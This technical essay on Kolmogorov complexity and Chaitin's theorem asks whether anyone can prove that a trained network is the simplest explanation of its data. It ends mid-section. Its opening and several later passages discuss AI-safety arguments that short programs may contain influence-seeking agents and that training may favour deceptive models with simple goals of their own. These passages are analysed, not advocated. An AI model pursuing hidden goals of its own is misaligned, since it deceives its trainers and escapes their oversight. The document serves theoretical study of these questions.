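# Limits on certifying that a learned model is the simplest explanation of its data

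## What it means for an explanation to be the simplest

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, makes simplicity measurable. It treats the facts as a string of zeros and ones and an explanation as a computer program that prints the string, so the simplest explanation is the shortest such program. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, Chaitin (1974) described a scientific theory as useful when it is much shorter than the observations and useless when it is as long as they are, since it could then simply be a copy of them.

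Some arguments in AI safety rely on this idea. One is that the shortest programs that predict a stream of data may contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the predictions. Another is that training favours deceptive models, because a model with simple goals of its own may be simpler than one with the goals its trainers intended. Both arguments compare the lengths of programs that nobody has written down. No general method finds the length of the shortest program for a string, and Chaitin's theorem limits what anyone can prove about that length in particular cases. It is unclear how much this matters for these arguments, since a claim of simplicity can be true without being provable, and a safety argument may not need a proof.

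### Measuring simplicity in bits

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the theory fixes a universal machine in advance. A universal machine is a computer or programming language that can run any program, such as LISP or Java with unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on that machine and then halts. Choosing a different universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

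Consider two strings of 24 bits:

010101010101010101010101

110100010111101001100010

The first string repeats "01" twelve times, and the second looks like a record of coin flips. Comparing their programs means little at this length, because the fixed parts of any program (the loop, the print instruction) take up more room than the string. If both strings continue in the same way to 10,000 bits, a program for the first needs a short loop and the number 5,000, which takes 13 bits to write. If the second really does come from coin flips, almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that contains all 10,000 bits and prints them.

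A string with no visible pattern may have a short program that nobody has thought of. The digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a program of fixed size can print the first n digits when given n, so their complexity grows only with the logarithm of n.

Still, most strings have no such program, and a count is enough to show it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than 10 bits is itself at most n − 11 bits long, and the number of programs that short is

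1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Therefore, fewer than one in 1,024 of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can have a program that saves more than 10 bits. For a saving of more than 20 bits, the figure is fewer than one in a million. The argument works for any way of encoding strings because it only counts the available descriptions. It shows that almost all strings can't be compressed by much, but it doesn't identify any particular string as incompressible.

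### The universal prior

Solomonoff wanted the measure for prediction. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave sequences of symbols prior probabilities based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. In the modern form, the universal prior (or Solomonoff prior) weights every program by 2 to the power of minus its length, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it:

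m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x.

For the sum to stay at or below 1, no valid program may be the beginning of another. This rule lengthens programs slightly, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of their length.

In the formula, m(x) is the probability that the machine prints x when its program is generated by coin tosses. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) uses the example of a hundred 1s in a row. Coin tosses produce that string directly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of a hundred bits. If a loop that prints a hundred 1s takes, for illustration, 40 bits on the chosen machine, coin tosses produce that program with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. The orderly string is therefore far more likely as the output of a random program than as a random string.

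The prior keeps every program that agrees with the data, not just the shortest, and averages their predictions by weight. In practice the short programs dominate. Leonid Levin proved that −log₂ m(x) equals K(x) up to a constant, so a single shortest program always carries at least some fixed fraction of the weight behind x.

### Four claims about programs

In the early 1960s, Chaitin took a course at Columbia University where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. For some exercises, no one could shorten the winning program. Chaitin recalls that the students knew that failing to find a shorter program did not prove that none existed. To be sure that the shortest program for printing the primes on their IBM 650 had, say, 28 instructions, they would have needed a proof, and they had no idea how to begin one.

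They lacked a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof or a program, that a mechanical checker can confirm. Only some claims about short programs have certificates.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This program outputs the data | A run that halts with the data as output | A run that halts with something else, or a proof that the program never halts |
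| This program is shorter than that one | A count of the bits | The same count |
| No shorter program outputs the data | Evidence against every shorter program, including those that run forever | One shorter program that works |
| The best program in class A is shorter than the best in class B | A program from A, plus evidence that no program from B is as short or shorter | A program from B, plus evidence that no program from A is shorter |

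If a program outputs the data x, running it will eventually confirm this, and the record of the run is the certificate. Counting the program's bits gives its length, which is an upper bound on K(x).

To claim that a program is the shortest one that prints a string x is to make a minimality claim, which requires a lower bound on program length. A 1,000-bit program has only finitely many shorter rivals, so one could in principle run them all and rule out most of them when they halt with the wrong output. The rest may never halt, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method decides whether a program will stop. A program that has been running for a century may be stuck in a loop or may be one step from printing x. Zhang (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in *What AI Cannot Solve*. They can discover compact descriptions, but waiting longer does not always reveal whether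 a shorter candidate will eventually produce the string. A stronger searcher can find better upper bounds but still lacks the lower bound.

Comparing the shortest programs in two classes is harder in one respect than testing whether a single program is minimal. Finding a shorter program refutes a false claim of minimality, but proving or refuting a claim about which class has the shortest program requires a lower bound on program length in one of the classes. Suppose someone has a 900-bit program from class A and the best known program from class B has 1,000 bits. Class B may still contain an undiscovered 800-bit program, so these lengths don't establish which class has the shortest program. If the classes are defined by how programs behave rather than how their code looks, there may also be no general method for telling which class a given program belongs to.

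These limits apply to certifying simplicity in general and do not rule out certificates in some particular cases. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, notes that for Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of a computer) with up to four states, researchers know exactly which ones halt, and that one can compute the complexity of some strings.

### Why no program computes K

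The proof comes from a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published early in the twentieth century and credited to G. G. Berry. The puzzle concerns "the smallest positive integer that nobody can name in under a hundred words". There are only finitely many phrases of under a hundred words, so some positive integers have no such name, and one of them is the smallest. But the quoted phrase names that integer in far fewer than a hundred words.

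One can blame the English version of the paradox on the vagueness of the word "name". In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin removes the vagueness by treating names as programs for a universal machine and measuring their length in bits. The paradox then becomes a proof by contradiction, which goes as follows.

No program can compute K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, for every string x. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it as a subroutine to go through all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity is at least a given number m. Such a string always exists, because only finitely many programs are shorter than m bits. The second program needs c bits for the subroutine and the search, plus at most about 2 log₂ m bits to write m in a form that marks its own end. So a program of about c + 2 log₂ m bits prints a string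 that no program shorter than m bits can print. This means m is at most about c + 2 log₂ m for every m, which is false when m is large.

Suppose a program could compute K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. Another program could then use it to search for a string with K(x) of at least m and print the first one it finds. This second program would need c bits, a number that doesn't depend on m, plus the bits needed to write m. Once m is large enough, that total is less than m, which is a contradiction. For example, if c is a million, take m to be two million. Writing m takes about 42 bits, so a program of about 1,000,042 bits would print a string whose shortest program has at least 2,000,000 bits. Therefore no program can compute K for every string.

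Vitányi proves that if a program gives the right complexity for some strings and no answer for the others, it can answer for only finitely many strings. Otherwise, one could run the same search over the strings it does answer for. For a string x of length n, writing out the complexity K(x) takes about log₂ n bits, and at every length there are strings for which even knowing x saves no more than a constant number of those bits.

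The theorem concerns general methods. For any particular string x, K(x) is a fixed number, and some trivial program prints it. Chaitin's theorem addresses whether anyone can prove which number it is.

### A search that finds the answer without showing it

K(x) does have a computable approximation from above. A program that contains an n-bit string x and prints it is not much longer than n bits, so a search for the shortest program can ignore anything longer. The search runs every remaining program for one step, then every one for two steps, then three, and so on. Whenever a program halts with x as its output, the search records the program's length if it is the shortest so far.

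The record is a whole number that can only fall, so it must eventually stop falling. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states formally that K(x) is the limit of a decreasing sequence of computable values, and that from some step onward every value equals K(x). The search therefore has the right answer after finitely many steps, but *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) adds that nobody can bound the number of steps in advance, and nothing marks the moment when the search reaches the answer. Grünwald and Vitányi describe this situation by quoting the statisticians Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover: "You know, but you do not know you know". If there were a test for whether the record was final, one could compute K(x) by running the search until the test came out positive, but computing K(x) is impossible.

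Vitányi shows that for any time limit applied to all strings, and any margin of error, there are infinitely many strings x for which the best upper bound found by then still exceeds K(x) by more than that margin. There is also no search that rises toward K(x) from below and eventually reaches it, because running it alongside the search from above would compute K(x) when the two met, which is impossible. According to Hu (2025) in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, people who use the theory present explicit programs or compressors to establish upper bounds, and do not in general expect to certify that any of them is optimal.

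Bruno Bauwens and colleagues, and then Jason Teutsch, found methods that take a string x and quickly produce a fairly short list of programs, at least one of which prints x and is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program that does. No method can in general identify such a program, even from this list, because its length would give K(x) to within a constant, and the Berry argument rules out computing even that approximation.

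### What a trained network is in these terms

All of this concerns strings, and a neural network does not look like one. But a network that works at finite precision on inputs of bounded size has only finitely many possible inputs, and for each it gives one of finitely many outputs. Its behaviour is a finite table. List the inputs in a fixed order, write the outputs one after another, and the result is a string with a Kolmogorov complexity like any other. (If the network gives probabilities, as a language model does for the next word, the table holds the probabilities. If it runs in a loop on its own unlimited output, the table describes a single pass.)

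A network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels and answers with a digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, about 10²³⁶. At four bits per answer, a table of its answers for every image would be too long to physically exist. But a short program can print the table by running the network on each image in turn. If the network has 100,000 parameters of 16 bits each, the table's complexity is at most 1.6 million bits plus the length of that program. The program would never finish in practice, but the bound still holds because K puts no limit on running time.

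Suppose someone offers a shorter program and claims that it computes the same function as the network. Running both on all 10²³⁶ images would check the claim in principle but is infeasible in practice, so even an upper bound on the length of the shortest program may need a proof of equivalence. The finite size of the function's input-output table doesn't help prove minimality either. The network always halts, but a proof would have to rule out every shorter program on the universal machine, and many of those never halt.

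"The simplest explanation" of a trained network's data is also ambiguous, because the data cover only part of the table. Suppose the inputs are the 256 strings of eight bits, the output is a single bit, and the training data give the correct output for 40 inputs. In all 40 cases, the output equals the last bit of the input. The simplest explanation of the training data is presumably "copy the last bit", whose full table is 0101…. But the other 216 rows are free, so 2²¹⁶ different tables fit the data perfectly. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 1,024 of them has a program shorter than 206 bits. A network that has learned one of the rest fits the training data just as well, but the shortest program for the function it computes is far longer than the simplest explanation of the data. Whether training tends to avoid such functions is an empirical question that can't be settled from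 the definition of K.

A network might also compute "copy the last bit" with a million parameters, in which case the file is long and the function simple. For a network that fits all its training labels, the three lengths stand in a fixed order, up to constants:

shortest program for the labels, given the inputs ≤ shortest program for the network's function ≤ size of the network.

The first inequality holds because any program for the whole function also yields the labels, and the second because the network is itself a program for its function. Only the size of the network can be read off directly. The malign prior argument concerns programs that print the observed data, whereas arguments about deception in trained networks concern the functions that networks compute, including their outputs on inputs outside the training data. A result about the shortest program for the data does not apply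 to these functions without a further argument about which of the functions that fit the data training produces.

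## Chaitin's theorem: why proofs of minimality run out

No program computes K(x) for every string, and a theorem that Chaitin published in the early 1970s shows that proving the complexity of a particular string is almost always impossible too. The theorem applies to sound formal theories, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine can list and that prove only true statements. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their work, is another if it is sound, as most of them believe.

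For any such theory that can express basic facts about programs, there is a constant c such that the theory proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than c". Yet the statement is true for all but finitely many strings x, because only finitely many programs have c bits or fewer.

### A search through all proofs

The proof resembles the Berry argument, but a search for proofs replaces the imaginary subroutine that computes K. Choose a number n and write a program that does the following:

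1. Go through all texts in order of length and check whether each one is a valid proof in the theory.
2. Check whether each valid proof ends with the statement "K(x) is at least n" for some particular string x.
3. At the first proof that does, print x and halt.

Suppose the theory proves a statement of this kind. Then the search program halts and prints a string x. Because the theory is sound, K(x) is at least n, so no program shorter than n bits prints x. If the search program is shorter than n bits, this is a contradiction, so the theory can't prove any statement of this kind.

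The search program is shorter than n bits for large n, because n is the only part of it that changes. Suppose the axioms, the proof checker and the search loop take 5,000 bits, and writing down n takes another 2 log₂ n bits. The total is about 5,024.6 bits for n = 5,025, just under n, and only about 5,040 bits for n = 1,000,000. This theory therefore can't prove a lower bound of 5,025 bits or more for any string, so c = 5,024 satisfies the theorem.

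Unlike the program in the Berry argument, this one exists, and anyone could run it. With n set to 5,025, it would run forever. If it halted, it would have printed a string that the theory had proved no such short program could print, so the theory would be unsound.

### Only finitely many minimality claims have proofs

A proof that an L-bit program is the shortest one for x also proves that K(x) is at least L. In the example, the theory can't prove this bound for any L of 5,025 or more, so it can't prove that any program that long is the shortest for its output. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰²⁵ shorter programs, and each prints at most one string, so the theory proves fewer than 2⁵⁰²⁵ minimality claims. Infinitely many such claims are true, since every string has a shortest program.

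Lower bounds that fall short of minimality can be more plentiful. If a theory can determine what every program of up to 40 bits does, it can prove "K(x) is greater than 40" for the infinitely many strings that none of those programs prints. These lower bounds all stay under the same ceiling, which doesn't apply to upper bounds, because running a program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most the program's length. For a string of a million bits, a theory might prove that K(x) is at most 900,000 but not that it is at least 5,025.

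### What sets the constant

Chaitin interpreted the constant as a measure of a theory's power. In his metaphor, ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. The proof makes this look plausible because the search program has to contain the axioms, so a theory with a short description gets a small constant.

But the proof only gives a constant that is large enough. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that the smallest constant that works has no real connection with a theory's strength or with the complexity of its axioms. He numbers all machines in a list and defines the complexity of a number as the position of the first machine that prints it, so position serves as program length. Reordering the list amounts to choosing a different programming language.

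One rearrangement makes the constant zero. Raatikainen moves a certain machine to position 0. This machine searches for a proof, in some chosen theory, that some number has complexity greater than 0 in the rearranged list. If it found such a proof, it would print the number, so the number's complexity would be 0 and the theory would have proved a false statement. A sound theory therefore has no such proof. If the chosen theory is ZFC, every sound theory from the weakest arithmetic up to ZFC has the same constant, 0, in this list.

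Another rearrangement makes the constant arbitrarily large. Raatikainen fills the early positions with machines that obviously print nothing, and puts a machine that prints the number 1 directly after them. Even a modest theory can then prove that the complexity of 1 exceeds an enormous number. He also puts the machine that prints the theory's axioms in position 1, so a theory of complexity 1 proves a lower bound vastly greater than its own complexity. This is consistent with Chaitin's theorem because the fixed overhead of the search program is enormous in such a language.

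Raatikainen grants that these lists are bizarre but replies that no way of numbering machines is privileged. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (Raatikainen, 2000) uses a similar rearrangement to argue against the claim that a theory's complexity limits how many digits the theory can determine of the probability that a random program halts.

Some of the arguments against the received view work without odd languages. Adding long, complicated definitions to a simple theory makes its axioms more complex but doesn't let it prove anything new about the old vocabulary, so the constant doesn't change. Adding the highest lower bound on complexity that ZFC proves to a very weak arithmetic, as a single axiom, gives the weak theory the same constant as ZFC, although it still can't prove most of mathematics.

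Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, traces the dispute to Michiel van Lambalgen, who pointed out in 1989 that infinitely many theories of increasing strength share the same constant. Chaitin narrowed his claim in 1992, observing that "N + 1 = 1 + N" is easy to prove even when N is a huge random number, which makes the text of the theorem far more complex than the axioms. He kept the claim that axioms can't yield a theorem *asserting* that a specific object is much more complex than the axioms. This restates Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, which gives an upper bound on the complexity a theory can prove but doesn't determine how close the theory can get to that bound.

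Raatikainen also proposed an exact source for the constant, namely the first machine in the list that never halts but that the theory can't prove never halts. He reasoned that the theory can't rule out that this machine will eventually print x, so it can't prove that the complexity of x is greater than the machine's position.

This turned out to be wrong. Ibuka, Kikuchi and Kikyo point out in *On Characteristic Constants of Theories Defined by Kolmogorov Complexity* that a theory may be unable to tell whether a machine halts and still be able to prove that it will never print x. They modify machines so that each one writes a 1 just before halting, so none of them can output 0. If the early part of the list consists of such machines, the theory can prove lower bounds on the complexity of 0 well beyond the machine Raatikainen had in mind. His number is never larger than the true constant, but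 it can be smaller by any margin. For two theories of different strength, there is even a list that gives them different values of his number but the same constant.

Capping the constant requires a program that, as far as the theory can prove, might print any string. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) note in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* that a standard self-reference argument produces one for Peano arithmetic. A simple version searches for a proof that it does not print x, for some string x. If it finds one, it prints x. In a sound theory it never finds one, because printing x would make the proved statement false. The theory therefore can't rule out any output for this program, so it can't prove that any string has complexity greater than the program's length.

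### How large the constant is for ZFC

There are no exact values of the constant for ZFC in any ordinary programming language, but a related search, for small Turing machines whose behaviour ZFC can't settle, gives a sense of scale. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed an explicit one with 7,910 states, where a state is roughly a line in the machine's table of instructions. Other people have since found much smaller ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record was 432 states in August 2025 and fell four times in October 2026, with the help of ChatGPT and Claude. The smallest machine listed there, which Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October 2026, has 215 states and comes with a computer-checked proof.

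The record machines search for a contradiction in ZFC and halt if they find one. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that these machines run forever.

A machine with two tape symbols has two instructions per state, and each instruction gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state (or a command to halt). A machine with 215 states therefore has 430 instructions of just under 10 bits each, or less than 4,300 bits in total.

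| Number of states | What is known or conjectured about ZFC | Approximate size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ZFC can settle every machine of this size | 46 bits |
| 20 | Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZFC fails by this size | 260 bits |
| 215 | ZFC can't settle at least one machine (October 2026) | 4,200 bits |
| 432 | The previous year's record | 9,300 bits |
| 7,910 | The 2016 machine | 237,000 bits |

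About 525 characters of plain text hold enough information to specify a program whose halting can't be decided in ZFC. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025), Aaronson wondered whether this might already happen for Turing machines with seven, eight or nine states, which would take under 100 bits to specify.

These machines give an upper bound on Raatikainen's number, not on Chaitin's constant, because ZFC may be able to prove that a machine that halts only on finding a contradiction will never print a given x. A program that bounds the constant must also search through proofs, and it needs extra code to recognise statements about its own output and to print a string. It may also be unable to use a shortcut that the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in a post about the 230-state machine, which works with a surprisingly small theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC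 is. That theory is enough for a machine looking for contradictions, but a program that bounds the constant has to track what ZFC itself can prove. An upper bound of some thousands of bits for ZFC is a reasonable guess in a language like this one, though the 215-state machine doesn't establish it.

### Whether interesting hypotheses lie below the ceiling

The theorem would matter less if every hypothesis people care about were shorter than the constant. Some, such as a compact set of physical laws, may well fit in a few thousand bits. Trained networks are much harder to fit. The digit-reading network described earlier takes 1.6 million bits to write down, so a program for its function would have to be about 320 times shorter to get under a ceiling of 5,000 bits. Such a program could exist, but that depends on the particular network. Models with billions of parameters would have to shrink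 far more.

Even below the ceiling, a proof of minimality may be infeasible. For a 1,000-bit program, the proof has to rule out almost 2¹⁰⁰⁰ shorter programs. The five-state machines give some idea of the difficulty. Each machine's table is only 46 bits long, but there are about 6 × 10¹³ possible tables, and settling which ones halt took a large computer-checked proof.

One could also raise the constant by changing the language, as Raatikainen did with his list of useless machines. We could then prove larger lower bounds on complexity, but the extra bits would come from the useless programs at the front of the list, and we would learn nothing new about the string.

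### Adding axioms about complexity

If a theory can't prove "K(x) is greater than n", one could add that statement as an axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues showed that Peano arithmetic with every true statement of this form added would prove every true universal statement of arithmetic, meaning every true claim that some checkable property holds for all whole numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a universal statement, so the extended theory would prove it if it is true.

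For any given n, adding a single axiom to Peano arithmetic lets it prove the exact complexity of every string whose complexity is below n minus a constant. Let r be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, whose complexity is at least n. The axiom is "K(r) is at least n", where K denotes complexity. Every earlier n-bit string has a program shorter than n bits, and one can run programs until such a program has been found for each of these strings. Bienvenu and colleagues show that this takes so long that every program of length up to n minus a constant that ever halts has halted by then. Given the axiom, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that any of these programs still running will never halt, which allows it to establish the exact complexities.

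Adding the axiom raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The same paper proves a general version of Chaitin's theorem, in which the theory with this axiom still can't prove any lower bound above n plus a constant. Proving that a million-bit program is minimal would require an axiom that already contains roughly a million bits of information about which programs halt.

The harder problem is knowing which axiom to add. No algorithm finds r for every n, because anyone who had r could use it to determine which programs halt. Someone would eventually expose a false axiom by running a short program that prints the string, but this could take arbitrarily long. Picking some other string and asserting that it is nearly incompressible is much safer but usually much less useful. For any sentence that Peano arithmetic can't prove, one can add axioms saying that K(x) is at least n − 10 for 1,023 out of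 every 1,024 strings of each length n, and still be unable to prove that sentence.

### Strings that come from coin flips

A high lower bound is easy to believe for a string generated by coin tosses. Let x be the results of a million tosses of a fair coin. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a million strings of that length have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. The claim "K(x) is at least 999,980" is therefore true with a probability of more than 99.9999 per cent, although the bound is far above any that the theory in the earlier example could prove. Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, allows a margin of 1,000 bits instead of 20, which brings the probability of error below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. One could add many such statements as axioms, each from fresh coin tosses, and still be practically certain that all of them were true.

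This evidence depends on knowing how the string was produced. Someone who receives the same million bits without their history can't tell them apart from the output of a short program that imitates coin flips. The probability also applies only if the coin was fair and nobody chose the string afterwards for some special feature.

An experimenter can use coin flips to make structured data with a known complexity. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin 1,000 times and repeats the resulting string a hundred times, which gives 100,000 bits of data. A program that stores the 1,000 bits and loops is about 1,000 bits long, plus a fixed amount. With a small fixed addition, any program that outputs the data can output just the original 1,000 bits, so a much shorter program would mean that the coin flips were compressible, which is very unlikely. The looping program is therefore close to the shortest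 one, with a calculable chance of error, though it may not be exactly the shortest. The method works only because the experimenter made the data, so it can't provide the same guarantee for photographs or human writing.

Shen and, later, Bienvenu and colleagues also asked whether random axioms could help to prove a statement chosen in advance. They can help only by luck. Call a string x of length n helpful if adding the axiom "K(x) is at least n − 20" would allow the theory to prove the statement, and suppose that more than one in 2²⁰ of the strings of length n are helpful. The theory can already prove, by counting, that the axiom is false for at most one in 2²⁰ of these strings. So it can prove that the axiom is true for at least one helpful string, though not necessarily for which one. Since the axiom for any helpful string implies the statement, the theory can prove the statement without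 a random axiom.

The claim that a particular trained model is the simplest explanation of its data is chosen in advance in this sense, so random axioms give no way to prove it if the theory couldn't already. But they may make some proofs much shorter. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if every proof with random axioms could be turned into an ordinary proof of comparable length, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, which most computer scientists don't expect.

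### Complex behaviour can still have a proof of compliance

Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved about an object's complexity. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies it to AI systems and draws a broader conclusion, close to the claim that nothing can be proved about complex objects. Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x that contains an input, the system's output and a policy, such as a rule about stopping distances. P(x) is the statement that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The paper assumes that compliant interactions are common enough for some of them to have very high complexity, which is reasonable because sensor data contain a lot of noise.

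Hasan then proves that, for all sufficiently large n, a sound formal theory proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) is greater than n". The proof correctly adapts Chaitin's by searching for a proof of the combined statement. But the result doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that true compliant instances can't be certified once their complexity exceeds a threshold. Chaitin's theorem already rules out proving that K(x) is greater than n, so the combined statement is unprovable even if P(x) is easy to prove on its own.

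Suppose a policy says a vehicle must not go faster than 30 kilometres an hour when its camera is on. The input x is a million bits of noisy camera data and a signal that the camera is on, and the system outputs a speed of 25. Compliance can be verified by reading the signal and comparing 25 with 30, and a formal theory can prove it in a few steps. The complexity of x may be close to a million bits, and the theory can't prove that it is at least 5,025 bits, but the proof of compliance doesn't involve complexity. Chaitin's own example of "N + 1 = 1 + N" works the same way.

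If a program can decide whether any given interaction complies, and the theory can follow the program's steps, then every compliant interaction has a proof of compliance, however complex the interaction is. Hasan's examples of collision avoidance and minimum stopping distance look like policies of this kind when applied to a single recorded interaction. Other policies are undecidable, such as a requirement that generated code never halts on any input. A fixed theory will fail to prove some true cases of compliance with these policies because of the difficulty of the property, which can affect very short programs as well as long ones.

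As a remedy, Hasan proposes that each output carry its own proof of compliance, which a checker then verifies. This can save the checker a lot of searching, but it can't get around a limit on what is provable, because an interaction with no proof in the checker's theory would have no proof to carry. If a proof exists, the theory could already certify that interaction, whatever its complexity.

Chaitin's theorem applies to compliance when the policy is about complexity. For example, a policy might allow a company to deploy a model only if it is the shortest program that fits the training data. Sufficiently large models could satisfy that policy without anyone being able to prove it.

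## Noisy data and the choice of programming language

Chaitin's theorem limits proofs that a program is the shortest one for its output. But even knowing the shortest program for some data would not be enough to identify "the simplest explanation" of them. Real data contain noise, which the shortest program has to reproduce along with any pattern. Which program is shortest can also depend on the programming language.

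### Separating pattern from noise

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times and gets 900 heads. Copying out the results takes 1,000 bits. A shorter description first gives the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits because there are 1,001 possibilities. It then identifies the sequence among the roughly 2⁴⁶⁴ sequences with 900 heads, which takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits, plus the fixed length of the program that decodes the description.

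If the sequence is typical of those with 900 heads, no program for it is much shorter than 474 bits. Only 10 of those bits describe anything that would recur if the person flipped the same coin again, and the other 464 record chance details of this particular sequence. The shortest program for the data therefore consists almost entirely of noise, and it need not mark where the pattern stops and the noise starts.

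A two-part description makes the division explicit by first stating a model and then the details that the model leaves open. In a version that Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1974, a model of the string x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Listing the set takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of it takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the fewest bits of detail that remain when the model may take up to α bits:

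h_x(α) = the smallest log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

For the coin flips, leaving out the fixed costs, some points on or near this curve are:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of 1,000 flips | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Any sequence with 900 heads | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Any sequence in one of 2¹⁰⁰ equal blocks of the sequences with 900 heads | 110 | 364 | 474 |
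| Exactly this sequence | 474 | 0 | 474 |

Three of the models have the same total, so total length is no basis for choosing between "900 heads" and "exactly this sequence". Kolmogorov's approach is to take the least complex model whose total is within a small allowance of K(x). The shortest description of that model is the minimal sufficient statistic, which here amounts to the 10 bits that give the number of heads. Larger models use their extra bits to encode noise, a problem statisticians call overfitting. With 520 heads instead of 900, the count and the details would take about 1,004 bits, more than copying out the results, so the count would not be worth including.

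The details must be counted as log₂|S| bits even when a shorter description exists. Vereshchagin and Vitányi illustrate this in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* with a sequence of coin flips that all land tails. If there are 1,000 flips, "print 1,000 tails" describes them in a few bits, whatever the model. If that shortcut were allowed, a fair coin would explain the data as well as a coin that always lands tails. Without it, the fair coin needs 1,000 bits of detail and the always-tails coin needs none.

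### What the structure function can and cannot provide

The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi connects short descriptions with good fit. They measure how well a model, a set S, fits the data x by its randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x|S), where K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S. A deficiency near zero means x is a typical member of S. For the coin flips, the set of all sequences of 1,000 flips has a deficiency of about 1,000 − 474 = 526 bits, because it doesn't reflect the excess of heads.

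The theorem is that, among models of at most α bits, the one with the shortest two-part description also has nearly the lowest deficiency. That deficiency is about α + h_x(α) − K(x), with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the length of x. The theorem holds for every individual string, even if none of the models is the true source, whereas most statistical guarantees hold with high probability over data from an assumed source.

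A small model need not fit well. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that the structure function can take essentially any shape, provided the total α + h_x(α) never rises as α grows and ends at K(x). For some strings, the total stays far above K(x) until the model is almost as complex as the string. Such strings can't be separated into a simple pattern and noise, although they may be well short of maximally complex. Leonid Levin had proved a similar result for Kolmogorov but never published it, because he didn't believe that strings containing much information about which programs halt could exist in the world. Whether real data ever behave this way is an empirical question.

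A search can approach the structure function from above, as it can K(x), but no algorithm computes it to any reasonable precision. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic even given both x and K(x). Certifying the length of the shortest program would therefore not be enough to separate the pattern from the noise.

### Shorter descriptions with worse models

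In *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, Adriaans and Vitányi examine what happens during a search for the shortest two-part description. Minimum description length (MDL) is a family of statistical methods that apply the same idea using practical codes. The search works like the one for K(x), but it looks for programs that print a set containing the data. It records the lowest total of the program's length and the bits needed to pick out the data in that set.

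The search eventually settles on a model that fits the data nearly as well as any other within a given length limit, but nobody can tell when this has happened. Before then, a shorter description of the data can come with a model that fits worse.

In one of their examples, the sample is the first 256, in alphabetical order, of the 512 ten-bit strings with an even number of 1s. These are exactly the ones that begin with 0. A model that lists the sample takes 2,560 bits and fits perfectly, because it leaves nothing more to specify. The model "an even number of 1s" takes only a few bits, but specifying which 256 of the 512 strings are in the sample takes another 507. The total falls from 2,560 bits to roughly 520, but the deficiency rises from about zero to about 500 because, under the new model, it is an accident that every string in the sample begins with 0. The model "begins with 0 and has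 an even number of 1s" is better than both, and a complete search would eventually find it.

The fit got worse because the list was longer than the shortest program for its set. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that the fit must improve if switching models lowers the total by more than the number of excess bits in the old model's program, plus a logarithmic margin. In the example, the list has about 2,500 excess bits, but the switch lowers the total by only about 2,040. Checking this condition in general requires a lower bound on the old model's complexity, which is the kind of claim that Chaitin's theorem restricts.

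(Another example in the paper fails as stated. It divides an n-bit string into three equal parts and gives the middle part a complexity of 4n/9, although copying that part out would take only n/3 bits. The example with even numbers of 1s is enough to establish the point.)

Compression may still be a good guide in practice. Adriaans and Vitányi cite considerable evidence that compression-based methods can learn grammars from real data, and suggest that special properties of those data or languages must explain this success.

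### How much the language can change

All of these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem guarantees that the complexities K_U(x) and K_V(x) of x on two universal machines U and V differ by at most a constant.

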